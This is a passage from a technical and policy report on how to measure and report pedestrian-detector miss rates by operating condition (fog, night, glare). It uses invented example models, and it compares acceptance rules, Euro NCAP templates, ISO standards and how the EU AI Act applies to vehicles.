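Averaging conflicting results rarely makes sense, because they often measure different things. Suppose a team tests 473 independent encounters in fog and the detector misses one pedestrian, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at 1%. Edited images, however, suggest a miss rate of 6% when visibility is below 80 metres. Only 20 of the 473 real encounters took place in fog that thick, and the detector found all 20 people. A detector with a 6% miss rate would find all 20 people 29% of the time, so both results could be right. The team needs more real encounters in dense fog. It would take 49 without a miss to rule out a rate of 6%, and 299 to show that the detector meets a 1% limit in dense fog alone.

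Once there are enough real encounters in the same narrow condition, they should decide the miss rate.

A conflict between test results and field records is urgent. Suppose the tests put the miss rate in glare below 1%, but after release a second sensor records 2,000 pedestrians in glare, on separate drives, and the camera misses 60 of them. At a rate of 1% it would miss about 20, and chance can't plausibly explain the other 40. The developer can start with the explanations that are easiest to check, such as a different software version or confidence threshold, and then look for a different definition of glare in the log, wrong labels and altered cameras. If none of these is the cause, the original sample probably left out a condition, such as dirty windscreens. The evidence no longer supports the claim for glare, so the developer should restrict use in glare until it finds the cause.

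A car can also pass a night trial because its radar makes up for a poor camera. The car may then be robust at night even though its vision model is not, and the safety case has to include the conditions in which the radar performs poorly.

Developers can nearly always find a reason to discount an unwelcome result, so it helps if they write down before testing which evidence will take precedence in each condition and what result would lead them to withdraw the claim.

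### A report with one row per condition

The table below is an example report for Model 1, the invented detector that performs poorly in low-sun glare. Its miss rate must be at most 1% by day and 5% in the other two conditions. Each drive supplied ten encounters, with a correlation of 0.1 between encounters in the same drive, so the design effect is 1.9. The fourth column gives the equivalent number of independent encounters.

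| Condition and measured limits | Exposure share | Encounters (drives) | Independent equivalent | Misses | Upper bound | Limit | People the labellers overlooked | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day: sun up, but not shining within 20° of the camera's axis | 97% | 3,800 (380) | 2,000 | 19 | 0.85% | 1% | Under 0.1% | Real | Met |
| Unlit night: sun down, below 1 lux at the pedestrian | 2.5% | 950 (95) | 500 | 38 | 5.8% | 5% | Under 1% | Real | Not shown |
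| Low-sun glare: sun shining within 20° of the camera's axis | 0.5% | 950 (95) | 500 | 380 | 44% | 5% | Under 5% | Real | Failed |
| Glare added to the daytime images | None | 3,800 (380) | 2,000 | 456 | 13% | None | Under 0.1% | Edited | None |

A report needs three possible verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. By day, the upper bound on the miss rate is within the 5% limit, so the detector passes. In glare, it clearly fails. At night, the result is inconclusive because the measured miss rate is 4%, but the test was too small to rule out a rate above 5%. If the measured rate stayed at 4%, the team would need about 1,350 independent encounters to show that the detector passes. The test doesn't show that the detector fails at night, but recording a pass would reward the team for testing too little.

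The column for overlooked people shows whether label errors could change a verdict. By day, the bound would rise only to about 0.95% even if the detector missed every person the labellers overlooked. Each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. Showing that labellers overlook fewer than 0.1% of pedestrians takes a lot of work, because it requires about 3,000 checks against better data, none of which finds an overlooked pedestrian.

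The edited images have a separate row with no verdict. The detector's miss rate was 12% on these images and 40% in real glare, so the edit is clearly too mild. Combining the two rows would have made the detector look much better than it is.

A full report would also give false alarms for each condition and state above the table which software version, threshold and camera the results apply to. It would need a row for any conditions the other rows don't cover, such as lit roads at night, which this invented domain leaves out.

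### Notes that belong with the table

Readers can't judge these numbers without knowing how the team obtained them. Tyukavina and colleagues note that many published maps come with poorly described accuracy assessments and no public reference data, which prevents anyone else from checking them. Their CEOS protocol has three reporting lists, which need few changes for a detector:

- For sampling, the team reports the population, the sampling unit, any clusters such as drives, and how it chose the strata. It also explains how it decided the number of cases in each one, including any cuts it made to save money.
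- For labels, it reports the source and date of the reference data, the labellers' training, the rules for unclear cases and the labellers' confidence in each label.
- For analysis, it reports the formulas, a standard error for every accuracy figure, and an error table weighted by each condition's true share. Raw counts from the table above would give 437 misses in 5,700 real encounters, or 7.7%, when the weighted rate is 0.785%.

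Under the protocol, map-makers should also say whether they count location errors separately from wrong classes. This matters for detectors too, because if a detector finds a pedestrian but draws too large a box, the overlap may fall below 0.5 and the evaluation will count a miss. A car might brake just as well with the oversized box, so the report should separate badly placed boxes from people the detector didn't find.

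Tyukavina and colleagues recommend publishing the label for every sampled unit. Test images are harder to publish, because a developer could train on them and invalidate any later test that used them. The protocol allows for this problem by letting map-makers withhold labels they intend to use for validating several maps, as long as they prominently explain why and publish other measures of label quality, such as how often labellers agreed.

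Euro NCAP's Technical Bulletin CA 003, the template for manufacturers' evidence on perception, covers some of the same ground. It asks for the software version, the sensors and their positions, and any measures that keep them working, such as a heating panel. Makers can enter results from four kinds of driving:

- targeted drives to collect data for training the perception system
- long studies of a few instrumented cars in normal use
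- large campaigns with test drivers
- data from customers' cars

The evidence can include track tests as well as recorded drives. Keeping these sources separate is useful because a detection rate from drives that supplied the training data will probably be too high.

The template is weaker on conditions. A maker enters the share of driving at night and the share on wet roads, but not the share on wet roads at night. If 20% of driving was at night and 10% was on wet roads, wet nights could make up anything from 0% to 10%. The only choices for the sky are "clear" and "cloudy", and the dataset table has no row for fog or low sun, although makers can claim good performance in both. Euro NCAP says it wants to know whether a maker has made reasonable efforts to validate the system, and doesn't intend to compare makers' figures. That may be a realistic aim while makers treat such figures as trade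 secrets. But evidence of effort doesn't show that the miss rate is low. A row for each claimed condition, with the number of encounters and misses, would provide evidence of that.

### Three rules for accepting a model

Even a complete report doesn't settle whether a model is good enough. A buyer or regulator could require a high average, good performance in the worst condition, or low expected harm. These rules can favour different models. Suppose they are:

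- The average rule allows an overall miss rate of at most 0.75%.
- The worst-condition rule allows at most 5% in any condition.
- The harm rule allows total harm equivalent to at most 10,000 daytime misses per million encounters.

The harm rule needs a weight for each condition. In the US figures for 2020 given earlier, unlit roads at night accounted for 14% of pedestrian crashes but 36% of the fatal ones, so a crash there was about 3.5 times as likely to be fatal as one elsewhere. That ratio can serve as a rough weight for a miss at night. For a miss in glare, the weight here is 2, which is a guess. Models 3 and 4 are new inventions:

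| Model | Day | Unlit night | Glare | Misses per million encounters | Weighted harm | Only rule it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 0.3% | 4% | 60% | 6,910 | 12,410 | Average |
| Model 3 | 1% | 4% | 4% | 10,900 | 13,600 | Worst condition |
| Model 4 | 0.7% | 1% | 20% | 8,040 | 9,665 | Harm |

The argument for the average rule is that it picks Model 2, which misses the fewest people. Model 2 detects almost 4,000 more pedestrians per million encounters than Model 3, and those people matter even though they are spread thinly over ordinary days. The rule also needs the least test data. However, its choice depends on the mix of conditions. In the northern country from the sampling example, where 10% of encounters are on unlit roads and 2% are in glare, Model 2 would have the highest overall miss rate of the three (1.9%, compared with 1.4% for Model 3 and 1.1% for Model 4).

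The worst-condition rule doesn't depend on the mix of conditions. If the miss rate is at most 5% in every condition, it is at most 5% in any mix of them. The rule also protects people who encounter the car mostly in conditions where the model performs badly, such as someone who crosses the same road at sunrise every morning. Model 2's excellent average doesn't reflect that person's risk. But the rule checks only whether each condition is within its limit, so it can accept the model that does the most harm overall. Its result also depends on where the team draws the boundaries between conditions.

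The harm rule comes closest to what people care about, and it accepts the model with the lowest expected harm. Its weakness is that the result depends on the weights, which are assumptions about how much harm each kind of miss does. Model 4 passes if a miss in glare does twice as much harm as a daytime miss, but it would exceed the limit at 2.4 times. At about seven times, Model 3 would do less harm than Model 4. Few developers could say with confidence where in that range the true weight lies, and they have an interest in choosing a low one.

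Map-makers also have to decide how much each kind of error matters. Tyukavina and colleagues point out that standard accuracy figures treat all confusions between classes as equally important, and they cite studies that weighted each confusion by its effect on a particular use of the map. They also see no universal threshold for acceptable accuracy. A map used to send police to stop illegal logging should have few false alarms, whereas one used to decide where to sample rare changes should have few omissions.

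The best rule for a safety-critical detector probably combines a maximum miss rate in every condition, so that no group of people faces an intolerable risk, with a limit on total harm. The team should apply both limits to upper bounds rather than measured rates. The rule also needs a limit on false alarms, since otherwise a detector could pass just by lowering its confidence threshold. None of the three models passes the combined rule. Model 4 comes closest, but its maker would have to improve it in glare or stop using it there.

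### Taking a condition out of use

Excluding glare from the domain works only if the car recognises glare and responds before it meets a pedestrian. The software that recognises glare is a second detector, usually called a monitor, and it can fail too. The miss rate that remains is

remaining miss rate = share of glare encounters in which the car still relies on the camera × miss rate in those encounters.

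Suppose each stretch of glare lasts 50 seconds and the car needs 5 seconds to detect it and slow down or hand over. If encounters with pedestrians are spread evenly over that time, 10% happen before the car has responded, even with a perfect monitor. If the monitor also fails to detect 5% of stretches, the car still relies on the camera in 5% + 95% × 10% = 14.5% of encounters. Model 4 misses 20% of pedestrians in glare, so its remaining miss rate would be 2.9%, which is within the 5% limit. For Model 2 it would be 8.7%, so excluding glare would not be enough.

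This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. If the same light makes both the monitor and the pedestrian detector fail, Model 4 could miss people in up to the full 14.5%. Testers should therefore run both together and count the encounters in which both fail. If they saw no such failure in 59 independent encounters, they would show that the remaining rate is below 5%. A system with a true rate of 2.9% would pass that test only about 18% of the time, so a larger sample that allows a few failures would be fairer.

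Glare is one of the easier conditions to exclude, because a car can calculate that the next turn will point it at the sun and respond in advance. That calculation doesn't cover reflections from a wet road or a glass building, and nobody can calculate the position of a fog bank or a greasy patch on the windscreen. The monitor's miss rate must be measured separately for each of these conditions, since a monitor that detects fog may miss grease. In the Tesla investigation, regulators' main concern was that the warning came too late or not at all.

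False warnings matter too and, as with errors in the driving log, even a low rate can be a problem. If a monitor wrongly reports glare in 1% of ordinary daylight encounters, about two of every three of its warnings will be wrong, and drivers may start to ignore it.

An excluded condition should therefore keep its row in the report, with the verdict "excluded". The row would give the share of cases the monitor recognises, the time the car takes to respond, and the remaining miss rate.

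Euro NCAP's rules discourage makers from excluding conditions. Under CA 003, a maker can claim a condition only if the function stays available in it, apart from temporary degradation. A maker whose car switches off emergency braking in glare can't claim the points for glare, but might be able to if the car left a poor system on. This is reasonable for emergency braking because a person is driving, and a system that detects some pedestrians is better than none, provided it doesn't brake for no reason. In a car that drives itself, leaving the driving system on with a poor detector could be more dangerous than switching the system off.

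### What standards and law require now

Three industry standards are most relevant to road vehicles. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing the sun. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. None of them sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians, so the developer has to choose and defend one. The European aviation regulator's guidance, described at the start, comes closer to requesting results by condition, since it calls for evidence across the whole operating domain, including edge cases.

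The EU's AI Act has the broadest legal requirements, which apply to "high-risk" systems, including many AI safety components in regulated products. Article 15 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The maker must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't require results for each condition. If it covered Model 1, the maker could apparently meet the disclosure rule by reporting a single accuracy figure of 99.2%.

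The European Commission's *Article 10* page is more helpful. The article requires test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to reflect the particular setting where people will use the system, and it requires makers to identify gaps in the data. But representative data can still contain too few rare cases. A representative set of 1,000 encounters would include about five in glare. The article lets makers meet these requirements by combining datasets, so they could presumably add a separate sample for each rare condition.

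Neither article binds carmakers directly. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few provisions of the Act apply to products in Section B of its first annex, and Articles 10 and 15 are not among them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* puts motor vehicles, drones and machinery in that section, and medical devices in Section A, where both articles do apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to Section B and postponed the main dates. The position is now:

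| High-risk system | Do Articles 10 and 15 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as biometric identification | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | No, but the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI in drones | No, but new aviation rules on AI safety components must take them into account | When regulators adopt those rules |
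| AI in cars | No, only through vehicle law | None in the Act |

The first two dates were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Union says it delayed them partly because technical standards were late. Systems already on sale by the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Cooley interprets this exemption as also covering further units of the same type and model. Whether retraining counts as a significant change will matter a lot for vision models, because retraining can alter the miss rate in one condition without changing the documented design.

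The European Union's amended Act also ties the term "safety component" to the provider's stated purpose. It excludes systems intended solely for user assistance or convenience, among others. This avoids heavy rules for harmless features, but a provider could be tempted to describe a detector as a convenience when people will rely on it for safety.

According to Palao and colleagues, car regulation concentrates on minimum performance under fixed rules and largely leaves out robustness. The AI Act leaves room for more detail in the fields it covers, because Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. A method that required a separate result for each operating condition would reveal poor performance in glare, even if lawmakers never agreed on a maximum miss rate.
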